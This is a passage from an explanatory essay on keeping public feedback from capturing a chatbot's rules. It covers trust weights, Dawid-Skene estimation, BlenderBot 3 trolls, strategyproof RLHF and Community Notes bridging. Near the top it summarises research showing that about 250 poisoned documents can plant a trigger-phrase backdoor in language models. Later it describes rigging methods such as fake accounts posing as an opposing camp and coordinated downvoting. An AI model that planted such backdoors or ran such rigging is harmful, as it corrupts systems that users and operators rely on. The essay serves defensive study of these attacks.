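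The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate positive and negative ratings. When the researchers switched to one that learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect on the invented claim was 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones. The researchers call the results comparable, but these figures are far below the 51% and 65% from the main experiments. They also acknowledge that commercial chatbots may have safeguards they could not test.

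Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of hostile examples also mattered more than their share when the attack was a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. One hundred planted documents were too few, but about 250 were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

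Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses much less data. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor in one of their experiments, but the speed varied.

These attackers could write training examples, which a user with a thumbs-down button cannot do. A group that captures a moderation policy also wants the change to affect everyone, so ordinary testing on painkiller questions would be more likely to reveal it than a backdoor, which stays hidden until someone uses the phrase. Still, both studies suggest that an operator shouldn't assume it is safe just because hostile ratings are a tiny percentage of its data. It should count them by topic before training, and compare the model's answers on those topics before and after.

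Votes that compare whole models are also vulnerable to rigging. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes from a public ranking site. They found that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The clearest example of a vocal group changing a widely used chatbot concerns a model's personality, not its moderation rules. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the model came back for paying subscribers.

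People had different reasons for wanting GPT-4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. In about 27% of them, users expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and in 13% they described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Some users said they had built their work around GPT-4o and that OpenAI had taken it away without warning.

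The campaign was at least partly organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts by theme and found that 11% were mainly about collective action and 10% about users' rights and AI governance. Both studies counted posts, so neither shows how many people took part or what share of ChatGPT's users agreed with them.

The campaigners had some lasting influence. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that feedback about the model's conversational style and warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it still retired the model on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly because they found GPT-4o's replacement cold.

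The 0.1% figure describes use in early 2026, after OpenAI had released newer models that borrowed some of GPT-4o's qualities. It may also include free users, who could not choose the model. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people objected in August 2025, and it does not show that 0.1% of users had captured ChatGPT.

Bringing GPT-4o back gave subscribers an option and left everyone else's answers alone, so it was not capture of a shared policy. The changes to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come closer to capture, since they affected people who had never asked for a warmer chatbot. But OpenAI does not appear to have stated how much influence users should have over a model's personality, so there is no stated standard for judging whether the campaigners had too much. The campaigners also failed to get what they most wanted, which makes it hard to argue that they controlled the outcome.

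OpenAI also added settings that let each user choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth. People who miss GPT-4o's manner can therefore get some of it back without imposing it on anyone else.

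## Weighting users and combining their judgments

If an operator counts every account equally, the 200 accounts in the painkiller example outvote the 150 people who want doses. The operator could instead use trust weights, which give more influence to people who have judged well in the past. Trust weights work best when somebody could check the answer, such as whether a dose the chatbot gave matches the packaging. They are much harder to justify when users disagree about what the rule should be.

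### The best weight for an independent judge

Suppose several users judge whether an answer breaks a rule. Only one verdict can be right, and both are equally likely at the outset. Each user decides independently and is right with a known probability p. The operator should give each user the following weight, add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total:

weight = log( p / (1 − p) )

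The logarithm is natural. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that this is the best rule when the votes are independent and the voters' accuracies are known.

A user who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. A user who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and five of them together get 2.03. If all five disagree with the more accurate user, the operator should still side with her, because she has a 54% chance of being right. With equal votes and a coin toss to settle ties, these six people would reach the right verdict about 77% of the time. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time because it always follows the most accurate user.

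A user who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, because their judgment is evidence for the opposite answer. If all users are equally accurate, they all get the same weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which applies the rule to answers from several language models, proves that a simple majority vote is the best choice in that case. So an operator with no evidence that some users judge better than others has no reason to weight their votes differently.

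The rule fails badly when users coordinate. If a sixth person who is right 60% of the time joins, and five of the six weaker judges copy the other one, the six have a combined weight of 2.43 and always outvote the 90% judge. But their shared opinion is right only 60% of the time, so the accuracy of the decision drops from 90% to 60%.

In the painkiller example, suppose there were a right answer and the operator assumed that each account was right 60% of the time. The 200 accounts would have a total weight of 81 and the 150 people a total of 61. If all the accounts were independent, the odds that the larger group was right would be more than 600 million to one. If one person ran the 200 accounts, they should have a combined weight of only 0.41, and the calculation would favour the 150 people even more heavily than it had favoured the 200 accounts. The operator could not detect the deception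 from the split between the groups, since 350 independent judges who were each right 60% of the time would divide, on average, 210 to 140.

### Estimating accuracy

In practice, the operator does not know how accurate its users are. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies the case where other people have to estimate each expert's accuracy, so the weights are only as good as those estimates. The operator can start with cases its reviewers have already settled and count how often each user gave the same verdict.

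Short records can produce misleading weights. A user who has been right five times out of five has an apparent accuracy of 100%, and therefore an infinite weight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. Five out of five then becomes six out of seven, for a weight of 1.79, and 50 out of 50 becomes 51 out of 52, for a weight of 3.93. A user with no record gets a weight of zero.

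Giving newcomers no weight protects the operator from someone who creates 200 accounts overnight. But it also ignores honest people who have never flagged anything before, and an attacker can get around it by waiting. If each of the 200 accounts correctly reported 50 obvious faults over a month, they would have a combined weight of 786 in the painkiller dispute, while the 150 people would have none if they were all new to flagging. Trust weights would then make capture easier than a plain count would. The operator can limit the damage by capping weights, keeping a separate record for each subject, and giving linked accounts one shared weight.

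When no one has established the right answers, software can estimate them together with each user's accuracy. The usual method is based on work Dawid and Skene published in 1979. In a small example, users A, B and C each judge the same ten refusals. All three agree on four, A and B are each outvoted once, and C is outvoted four times.

1. The software takes the majority verdict as a first guess at the right answer. A and B agree with it nine times out of ten and C six times, so their estimated accuracies are 90%, 90% and 60%.
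2. It uses those figures to work out how likely each majority verdict is to be right. Where C disagrees with A and B, the chance is 98%. Where A or B is outvoted, it is only 60%, because the majority includes C.
3. It recalculates each user's accuracy, counting uncertain verdicts in proportion to their probability. A and B fall to 89% and C to 52%.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing, with A and B at 89% and C at 50%.

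The software rates C as a guesser, which is reasonable because C agrees with each of the others on exactly half the cases. But the rating is based only on who agrees with whom. If one person controls both A and B, their agreement looks like accuracy, and C may be the only honest user of the three.

### Helpers and trolls on BlenderBot 3

Meta had to deal with unreliable users when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to American adults in 2022. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each message, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "Rude / Inappropriate" (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). Paid online workers then judged a sample of the rated messages from a smaller version of the chatbot. They agreed with 70% of the thumbs-up ratings and 79% of the thumbs-down ratings. The researchers counted a message as disliked if any of three workers disliked it,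 so a majority vote would have agreed with more of the thumbs-up ratings and fewer of the thumbs-down ratings.

A companion study by the same team, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), looked for ways to learn from the "helpers" among these users while ignoring the "trolls". The researchers built a test called SafetyMix from messages that paid workers had written and labelled as safe or unsafe. They assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and made half the users trolls. A standard troll reversed 80% of its labels. The researchers then trained a classifier on 200 of these messages and measured its errors on 1,000 others with correct labels.

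To find suspicious labels, they split the training data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part they had held back. They could then remove individual messages on which the model and the user disagreed, or remove everything from users who disagreed with the model too often. A third option did both. A fourth gave each message a score that combined its own trustworthiness with the average for the same user's other messages:

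score = α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other messages)

The constant α sets how much the message itself counts. If α is one half, a plausible message with a trust of 0.7, from a user whose other messages average 0.2, scores 0.45. The software removes messages below a chosen threshold.

The table gives the classifier's error rate as a percentage. The last three columns describe what the trolls did.

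| Method | No trolls | Reversed most labels | Called everything unsafe | Submitted only disguised harm, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4 | 31 | 22 | 21 |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5 | 19 | 21 | 31 |
| Remove suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 21 | 38 |
| Remove both | 5 | 12 | 10 | 28 |
| Combined score | 4 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Ju and colleagues got the best results by looking at the user and the message together. They conclude that judging users works better than judging single messages, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. Their results support a slightly narrower claim, as removing whole users did worse against standard trolls than removing single messages, since even trolls gave some correct labels.

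The last kind of troll is the most worrying for moderation. These users submitted only harmful messages that were hard for a classifier to recognise, and marked them all as safe. Against them, every filter in the table made the classifier worse than using no filter. A group that wanted a chatbot to give out dangerous doses could copy this tactic by praising harmful answers that contain no obvious warning signs.

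The researchers also tested the combined score on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. It identified bad messages more reliably than a method that looked at each message alone. But the test measured whether people wrote offensive or low-quality messages, not whether they gave dishonest ratings, and people who do one may not do the other.

The team's next paper, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), contains some evidence that they don't. The team sorted about 227,000 BlenderBot 3 conversations into standard and adversarial ones, using a classifier that detected unsafe messages. Paid workers then judged 46% of the chatbot messages that users had flagged as inappropriate to be good, as well as 38% of those flagged as off topic and 53% of those flagged as nonsensical, compared with 83% of messages that had no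 rating.

The workers rejected a larger share of "inappropriate" flags in adversarial conversations than in standard ones (50% versus 44%). But they upheld slightly more of the "off topic" and "nonsensical" flags, perhaps because the chatbot gave worse answers in adversarial conversations. An operator that ignored flags from rude users would therefore discard many correct flags.

Xu and colleagues used the ratings and the workers' judgments to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the original. This suggests that a chatbot can learn from the public despite trolls, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from handling trolls well, because the new model was also trained on far more data.

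### Trolls who lie consistently

Comparing each user with the crowd stops working when trolls outnumber everyone else. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) borrowed a solution from the marking of exam essays, where some markers are stricter than others. Several users rate each message, then latent class analysis sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how each user tends to label each group. Like the method in the three-user example, it needs no correct labels to check against.

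Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages, and assigned each message to five users at random. Either 50% or 90% of the users were trolls. "Diligent" trolls reversed the correct label and "lazy" trolls chose a label at random, and both types did so on either 80% or 95% of their messages. The other users, called helpers, made mistakes 5% of the time.

Surprisingly, the method recovered the right labels with high accuracy when 90% of users were diligent trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. A majority vote of five users would then be right only about 2% of the time. But once the software has identified the users who are wrong 95% of the time, their labels are as informative as those of users who are right 95% of the time. The earlier formula gives such a troll a weight of −2.94. Lazy trolls did more damage because random labels contain no information. When they made up 90% of users and labelled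 95% of their messages at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

The method can use the ratings to sort messages into two groups and users into two camps, but it needs an assumption from outside the data to determine which group is safe and which camp is honest. Ilagan assumed that the larger group of messages was safe, because a decent chatbot should produce more safe messages than unsafe ones. No similar assumption is available in a dispute over painkiller doses. The software could separate users who want the chatbot to give doses from users who don't, but calling either camp the trolls would be arbitrary.

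The method also faces practical obstacles. Each user in the simulation rated about 20 messages, but many chatbot users never rate one. Users would have to see other people's conversations, which creates a privacy problem. The method also cannot use anyone who always gives the same label. This would exclude all 350 accounts in the painkiller example, because each side filed only one kind of flag. To include them, the operator would have to give both sides the same mixed set of cases to judge.

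A serious attacker is also unlikely to lie about everything, since someone who wants to change one rule has no reason to lie about the others. If an attacker answers honestly about spam, malware and harassment and lies only about painkillers, a method that estimates one set of habits per user will rate them as accurate.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) later applied this kind of estimation to preference tuning in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. People compare two answers and either choose one or call it a tie. For each person, software estimates how likely they are to give each verdict when the true preference is for one answer, the other or neither. It can then distinguish someone who makes mistakes from someone who calls everything a tie. The estimates improve with each round but can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

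The method also gives a comparison more influence on training when reliable people agree on it. If five equally reliable people split three to two, the agreement score is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a unanimous vote scores 1. The difference in influence is much smaller, because the final formula gives even an evenly divided comparison at least half the influence of a unanimous one. Huang, Zong and their co-authors report better results than standard training on several benchmarks. Their method still assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference, although they describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct.

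### Mean and median

Weights set how much each person's answer counts, but the operator also needs a rule for combining the answers. Suppose seven users each choose how strict the chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest choices are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 5.

Suppose the user who wants 8 reports 10 to make the chatbot stricter. This raises the mean to 5.29 but leaves the median at 5, because she was already above the middle. Reporting a number below 5 can only lower the median, which is the opposite of what she wants. So if the operator uses the median, and each person prefers a result closer to their own level, nobody can gain by lying about that level.

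The median protects the operator from exaggeration but not from Sybil accounts. If she reports 10 and adds three accounts that also report 10, the median of the ten values is 6.5 and the mean is 6.7. Anyone who controls more than half the reports can set the median at any level. The 200 painkiller accounts make up 57% of those that flagged the topic, so whoever controls them could do this within that group. If all 1,000,000 users reported a level, the same accounts could move the median by at most 100 places in the ranking, which would probably make no noticeable difference.

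On a yes-or-no question, the median gives the same result as a majority vote, so it offers no extra protection. When the operator applies it to several settings separately, it can also produce a combination that no user wants. Suppose three users each want the chatbot to add a different warning, and only that one, to its answers about painkillers. Two of the three oppose each warning, so the median for every warning is "off" and the chatbot gives none.

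### The price of removing the incentive to lie

Preference tuning usually combines ratings in ways that reward exaggeration. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how far training can avoid this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference tuning, people called labellers supply the ratings. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can expect a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report.

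The paper proves that two existing methods fail this test, including one designed to maximize labellers' average satisfaction. In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can make that method's results almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, she pretends to care strongly about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, and this gives her more influence over the features that do matter.

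If a method is strategyproof, meaning that no labeller can gain by lying, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best possible model would give, where k is the number of labellers. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular labeller or only ever choose between two particular options. That labeller may disagree with everyone else, and the two options may be almost worthless to everybody. In ordinary disputes, the loss of satisfaction may be much smaller than in this worst case.

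The median seems to escape the theorem because it applies to a narrower problem. The theorem allows people to rank the options in any order, while the strictness example assumes that everyone prefers levels closer to their own. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar restriction to build a method that almost removes the incentive to lie:

1. From each labeller's comparisons, the software estimates how much that person values each feature of an answer, such as caution or detail.
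2. It works out a range of plausible values around each person's estimates, because a limited number of comparisons leaves some uncertainty.
3. It takes the median across labellers for each feature separately. The uncertainty in the estimates produces a range of possible medians.
4. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

The limit on what a labeller can gain by lying shrinks as she supplies more comparisons, and halving it takes about four times as many. The method also gets closer to the best possible result as the number of labellers grows, if each supplies enough data. When the number of labellers doubles, each must supply about four times as many comparisons to keep the guarantee on estimation errors equally strong. That requirement is poorly suited to public feedback, which usually comes from many people who each give very little.

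The guarantee also requires a labeller's satisfaction to be a weighted sum of known features, and the chatbot to be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. A real chatbot might not be able to become more cautious about overdoses without becoming less helpful to parents.

For an operator worried about capture, the larger limitation is that the definition considers one labeller at a time, so it does not cover groups that lie together or one person with many accounts. The researchers also assume that the labellers represent the population the chatbot serves, but people who volunteer flags may not. A strategyproof method also does nothing about sincere opinions, so it would not help if the 200 painkiller accounts belonged to 200 people who really want the chatbot to withhold doses.

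### When a minority disagrees

The main objection to trust weights is that they can penalize people for belonging to a minority. Suppose two users each judge 100 cases. Everyone agrees on 80 of them, and a minority honestly disagrees on the other 20. If the operator treats the majority verdict as correct, a user from the majority can score 100 out of 100, for a weight of 4.62 after the adjustment for short records. An equally careful user from the minority scores 80, for a weight of 1.35. She has less than a third of the majority user's influence because she disagreed on the 20 cases where her view was most needed.

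If the operator calculates weights from the disputed cases alone, her estimated accuracy is close to zero and her weight is negative. The software then counts her objection as evidence for the majority. Setting a minimum weight of zero prevents this, but her judgments then have no effect on the result.

Groups judge harmful language differently. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 social media posts concerning eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. The posts came from a dataset of machine-written text, and a language model had added surrounding comments to many of them. Three members of the group in question and three non-members rated each post. All 828 raters lived in the United States.

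The two sets of raters disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. Some of that is chance, since there were only three people on each side, but there were also statistically significant differences in the ratings. Outsiders more often saw harm where members of the group did not, particularly in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that group members recognised. An operator that weighted users by their agreement with outsiders could therefore block too many conversations about some groups and too little abuse of others.

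The effect on a trained classifier was smaller than the disagreement might suggest. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of labels and tested each version against group members' judgments. The model matched those judgments 75.2% of the time when trained on group members' labels, 74.9% when trained on a majority vote of everyone, and 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels. On the 669 test posts, training on members' labels produced about two more matches than the majority vote and about 19 more than outsiders' labels. The test also favours members' labels because it treats members' judgments as correct. The results therefore support including members of the affected group much more clearly than excluding everyone else. Members also disagree among themselves, and the researchers warn that a group's combined score hides that range of views.

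Defenders of trust weights can partly answer the objection by separating mistakes from differences of opinion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first "label noise", where people get an answer wrong, and the second "preference ambiguity", where several answers may be valid. The operator can use weights for questions of fact and equal votes for questions of value. In the painkiller example, a user's record may be relevant to whether a stated dose matches the packaging, but it is not a good reason to give her a larger say in whether the chatbot should state doses at all.

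The operator can also test whether users judge consistently. If someone gives opposite answers to the same case a few weeks apart, the operator has reason to doubt both answers without comparing her to other users. A consistent member of a minority would pass this test, but so would a consistent liar. Removing inconsistent users can also change the outcome substantially. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings of the kind companies use for preference tuning. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many ratings do not express a real preference, so developers should check for this before deciding how to combine them.

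An operator could also measure users' reliability against others in a similar position. For a question about anti-seizure drugs, it could compare patients with epilepsy with each other, so they aren't marked down for disagreeing with people who don't take the drugs. But the operator has to collect sensitive information to know who belongs to the group. Bridging, which requires support from people who usually disagree, could avoid the need to identify groups.

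Whichever approach it chooses, the operator should calculate each result with and without the weights. If the results differ, someone should find out whose votes the weights reduced, and why, before the rule changes for everyone.

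## Requiring agreement across opposed groups and sampling raters at random

Trust weights cannot settle a dispute between two camps whose members all judge carefully. Bridging is designed for such disputes because it requires support from both camps, whatever their sizes. A separate problem is that the people who turn up to vote on a rule are often the ones who feel most strongly about it, and a random panel deals with that.

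Most of the evidence on bridging comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X used a simple majority rule until 28 February 2022, when it switched to bridging, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Meta has since adopted notes for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in place of outside fact-checkers, according to its *Community Notes* page. Because these volunteers judge notes on public posts rather than rules for a chatbot, the findings apply only in part.

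### How the score works

X's software predicts how each volunteer will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms have these meanings:

- μ is the general level of ratings across all volunteers and notes.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. It is high for someone who calls most notes helpful.
- i_n is the note's own helpfulness, after the other terms have explained as much of its ratings as they can.
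- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, expressed as a position on a line. The software infers it from past ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike end up close together.
- f_n is the note's viewpoint on the same line. Multiplying it by f_u gives a positive number when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and a negative number when they are on opposite sides.

Nobody specifies in the software what the line represents. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the line with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it roughly follows the left-right divide.

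The software looks for the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings. It also penalises large values (regularisation), which stops it from drawing strong conclusions from a few ratings. The penalty on i_u and i_n is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoints. The online explainer *Community Notes by X* points out that this pushes the software to explain ratings by viewpoint wherever it can.

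X shows a note to everyone only if i_n passes a threshold of about 0.40. With an average rating, a note could pass because one large camp liked it, or because lenient people happened to rate it. The formula attributes such support to f_u·f_n and i_u, so i_n rises only when people on both sides like the note more than their viewpoints would predict. X also limits how one-sided a note can be. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5.

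### Where majority and bridging part ways

Suppose 100 people rate two proposed rules for a chatbot. Ninety have a viewpoint of −0.5 and ten have +0.5. All 90 approve rule A and all ten reject it, while 60% of each side approve rule B. To keep the sums short, this example leaves out the penalties and the raters' leniency, and combines μ and i_n into one bridging score.

For rule A, the formula has to predict 1 at a viewpoint of −0.5 and 0 at +0.5. The line through those two points has a slope of −1, which is the rule's viewpoint, and a height of 0.50 at the midpoint, which is its bridging score. For rule B, the prediction is 0.60 on both sides, so the line is flat.

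| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 90 | 100% | 60% |
| Approval among the ten | 0% | 60% |
| Average rating | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Rule's viewpoint (f_n) | −1 | 0 |
| Bridging score | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A majority vote favours rule A, while bridging favours rule B. To compare the scores with X's threshold, the operator would first subtract μ, which Truong and colleagues report as 0.17 on X's full data. That leaves 0.33 for rule A and 0.43 for rule B, so only B would pass, although the penalties in the real system would change both numbers.

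If the larger camp recruits another 900 like-minded people, rule A still scores 0.50, which is why bridging appeals to an operator worried about brigades. But bridging also gives each person in the smaller camp much more influence than each person in the larger one. If one of the 90 changes her mind about rule A, its score falls by less than 0.006. If one of the ten does, it rises by 0.05, nine times as much.

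That isn't capture if the operator has announced that it uses bridging, but bridging may still be the wrong rule. Ninety of the 100 people wanted A, but they get a rule that 40 people dislike. If the smaller camp wants the chatbot to hand out dangerous doses, bridging lets it block a sensible restriction that nearly everyone else supports. This is another reason to keep the most serious dangers under fixed rules.

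In the painkiller example, suppose the 200 accounts that want the chatbot to withhold doses are all on one side of the line and the 150 people who want doses are all on the other. A rule to withhold doses and a rule to give them would each score 0.50. Neither side can raise its score by adding supporters, but either could raise it by drafting a rule that some opponents accept. A rule that gives the dose printed on the packaging, with the daily maximum and a warning, might win some over.

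### Disagreements that the line misses

That result depends on the line measuring the right disagreement. If the line stands for politics, and people on the left and right are equally likely to want painkiller doses, those who want them and those who don't will both be spread evenly along it. The formula then has no difference in viewpoint to remove, so the bridging score is just the average rating, and the 200 accounts win with 57%.

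Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found a version of this problem on X. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note a position on two lines instead of one. In a separate test on ratings the model had not seen, the second line reduced prediction errors by 6%, and a third reduced them by only another 0.3%. One line corresponded to the political left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the other as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID and Ukraine were the furthest out on it.

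They then looked at notes that barely divided people politically and had at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement over institutions, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Using a model with two lines would not have got them published under the current threshold either, because their i_n was low in both versions. But the single-line model doesn't show that people at one end of the institutional divide found these notes helpful.

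Questions about medicines could easily divide a chatbot's users by trust in doctors and health agencies more than by politics. An operator that placed users on a single line, as X does, might mistake agreement between left and right for agreement between people who trust official advice and people who don't. Requiring support across both divides would let fewer rules pass, while accepting support across either one would let more pass, including some that a large group strongly opposes.

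X's engineers worry that adding lines might lead the software to bridge differences that don't matter, such as whether people like jokes in a note. Sparse data makes this more likely. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) reports that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, so the software has little data for estimating positions on each added line.

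Using more lines does not protect small minorities. Suppose 1% of users have epilepsy and all of them oppose a new rule on anti-seizure drugs that everyone else approves. If these patients are spread evenly along the line, the rule scores 0.99. Bridging protects them only if they also disagree with everyone else on the questions that define the line. Otherwise, the operator would have to consult them separately.

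### Manufactured agreement

Bridging gives the smaller camp so much influence that an attacker gains more by appearing to belong to it than by adding accounts to the larger one. In the rule A example, adding ten fake accounts to the 90 supporters would leave the score at 0.50, but adding ten fake supporters to the other camp would raise approval there from 0% to 50% and the score to 0.75.

The software infers an account holder's viewpoint from the account's ratings, which are chosen by whoever controls the account. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tests how far an attacker could exploit this by running accounts that generally seem to disagree but all support one chosen note. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam previously interned on the same team. They disclose these ties, which helped them get a defence into the live system but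 also gave them an interest in showing that the system can be defended.

The researchers ran the attack only in simulation, on historical data from X. Among notes scoring below the median, an attacker could push up to 10.7% over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. That figure assumes the fake accounts can adopt any viewpoint found among real users. With the narrower range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached, it was 7.0%. Notes that already scored close to the threshold were easier to push over it. None of the notes that scored low enough for X to label them "not helpful" could be pushed over it with so few ratings.

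The estimated cost was about $30 a note, almost all of it for ten phone plans, since X requires a verified number. The estimate seems to leave out the work of giving each account a convincing history, but an attacker could reuse the same accounts on other notes. The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, because one low rating can tilt the fitted line. They consider this undesirable, and a chatbot operator should test its own formula for the same fault before relying on it.

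The simulation covered only the core formula and assumed that nobody else rated the note in response. X has several other safeguards, which Selvam and colleagues describe:

- Software looks for accounts that rate the same notes in unusually similar patterns. X can discard their ratings, or recalculate scores without them and see which notes change most. An attacker who reuses accounts becomes easier to detect.
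- X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the score falls too low, the note has to collect more ratings.
- A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the line, and sometimes more. This stops a one-sided brigade but does little against accounts that pose as both sides.
- After a note provisionally passes, X can hold it back while it gathers more ratings.
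- Raters can attach reasons to their ratings, such as that a note is inaccurate or abusive. X uses these separately from the formula.
- X invites some contributors to rate particular notes and calculates a separate score from their ratings. If that score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not show the note.

X added the check on invited ratings because of this research. Everyone can still rate any note, so notes keep the ratings of people who come across them by chance. But an attacker can no longer count on getting enough accounts into the invited sample. If X invited 1% of contributors at random, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample, which would raise the estimated cost from $30 to about $3,000 a note. A company or government could still pay that, but it would have to run about 1,000 accounts without being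 detected from their ratings.

### Blocking is easier than passing

An attacker who only wants to stop a note can disrupt the agreement it needs, without having to fake any. Truong and colleagues tested this with simulated raters and X's published code from June 2025. When about 20% of raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes with a particular slant, none of those notes appeared, while notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their own views, a coordinated group of as few as 5% of raters could suppress at least 90% of the notes it targeted.

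X tries to exclude unreliable raters by removing those whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, this worked when there were few hostile raters. Once about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, they shifted the outcomes towards their own ratings, so the filter no longer removed them. Trust weights based on agreement with other users can fail in the same way.

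These percentages are shares of raters, not of all users. The 200 painkiller accounts would be 17% of raters if only 1,000 other people rated.

Columbia Journalism Review reports that in one real campaign, a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had reached "helpful" status about three hours after its author proposed it, and it lost that status about a day after the appeal. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least 20 other appeals by that channel and one other.

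Notes can also disappear without an organised campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) links many disappearances to negative ratings from a small group of people with dissimilar viewpoints. Their objections might be partisan, or they might have spotted a fault that earlier raters missed. A chatbot operator can't tell which from the ratings alone, so if support for a rule collapses, the operator should read the objections before concluding that the rule is under attack.

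The influence of a few people is a problem even when they are all sincere. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of contributors supply roughly 80% of the ratings, and that the most active are more politically polarised than the rest. They reran X's software with different sets of raters and found that a note's outcome often depended on a few dozen very active people.

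X may also encourage raters to conform. A contributor earns the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome, and loses points for ratings that don't. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that people may therefore vote for what they expect to win. Such voting is particularly harmful to bridging, which relies on people in each camp rating honestly. A chatbot operator can avoid the problem by never making the right to vote depend on agreement with past decisions.

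### Drawing raters by lot

A random panel removes the advantage a group gains by mobilizing its members to vote. The operator makes a list of eligible accounts, draws some at random and asks only those people to judge the rule. It should close the list before it announces the question, so that nobody can create accounts to vote on it.

If the chatbot's operator draws 1,000 of its 1,000,000 users at random, the group of 200 accounts will have an average of 0.2 members on the panel and an 82% chance of having none.

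One person would need about 111,000 accounts to make up a tenth of the panel on average. The number is higher than 100,000 because the fake accounts also enlarge the pool from which the operator draws. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an account on X costs $3 a month, so 111,000 of them would cost about $333,000 a month. Accounts would be much cheaper on a chatbot that asks only for an email address, so a panel still needs some protection against Sybil accounts.

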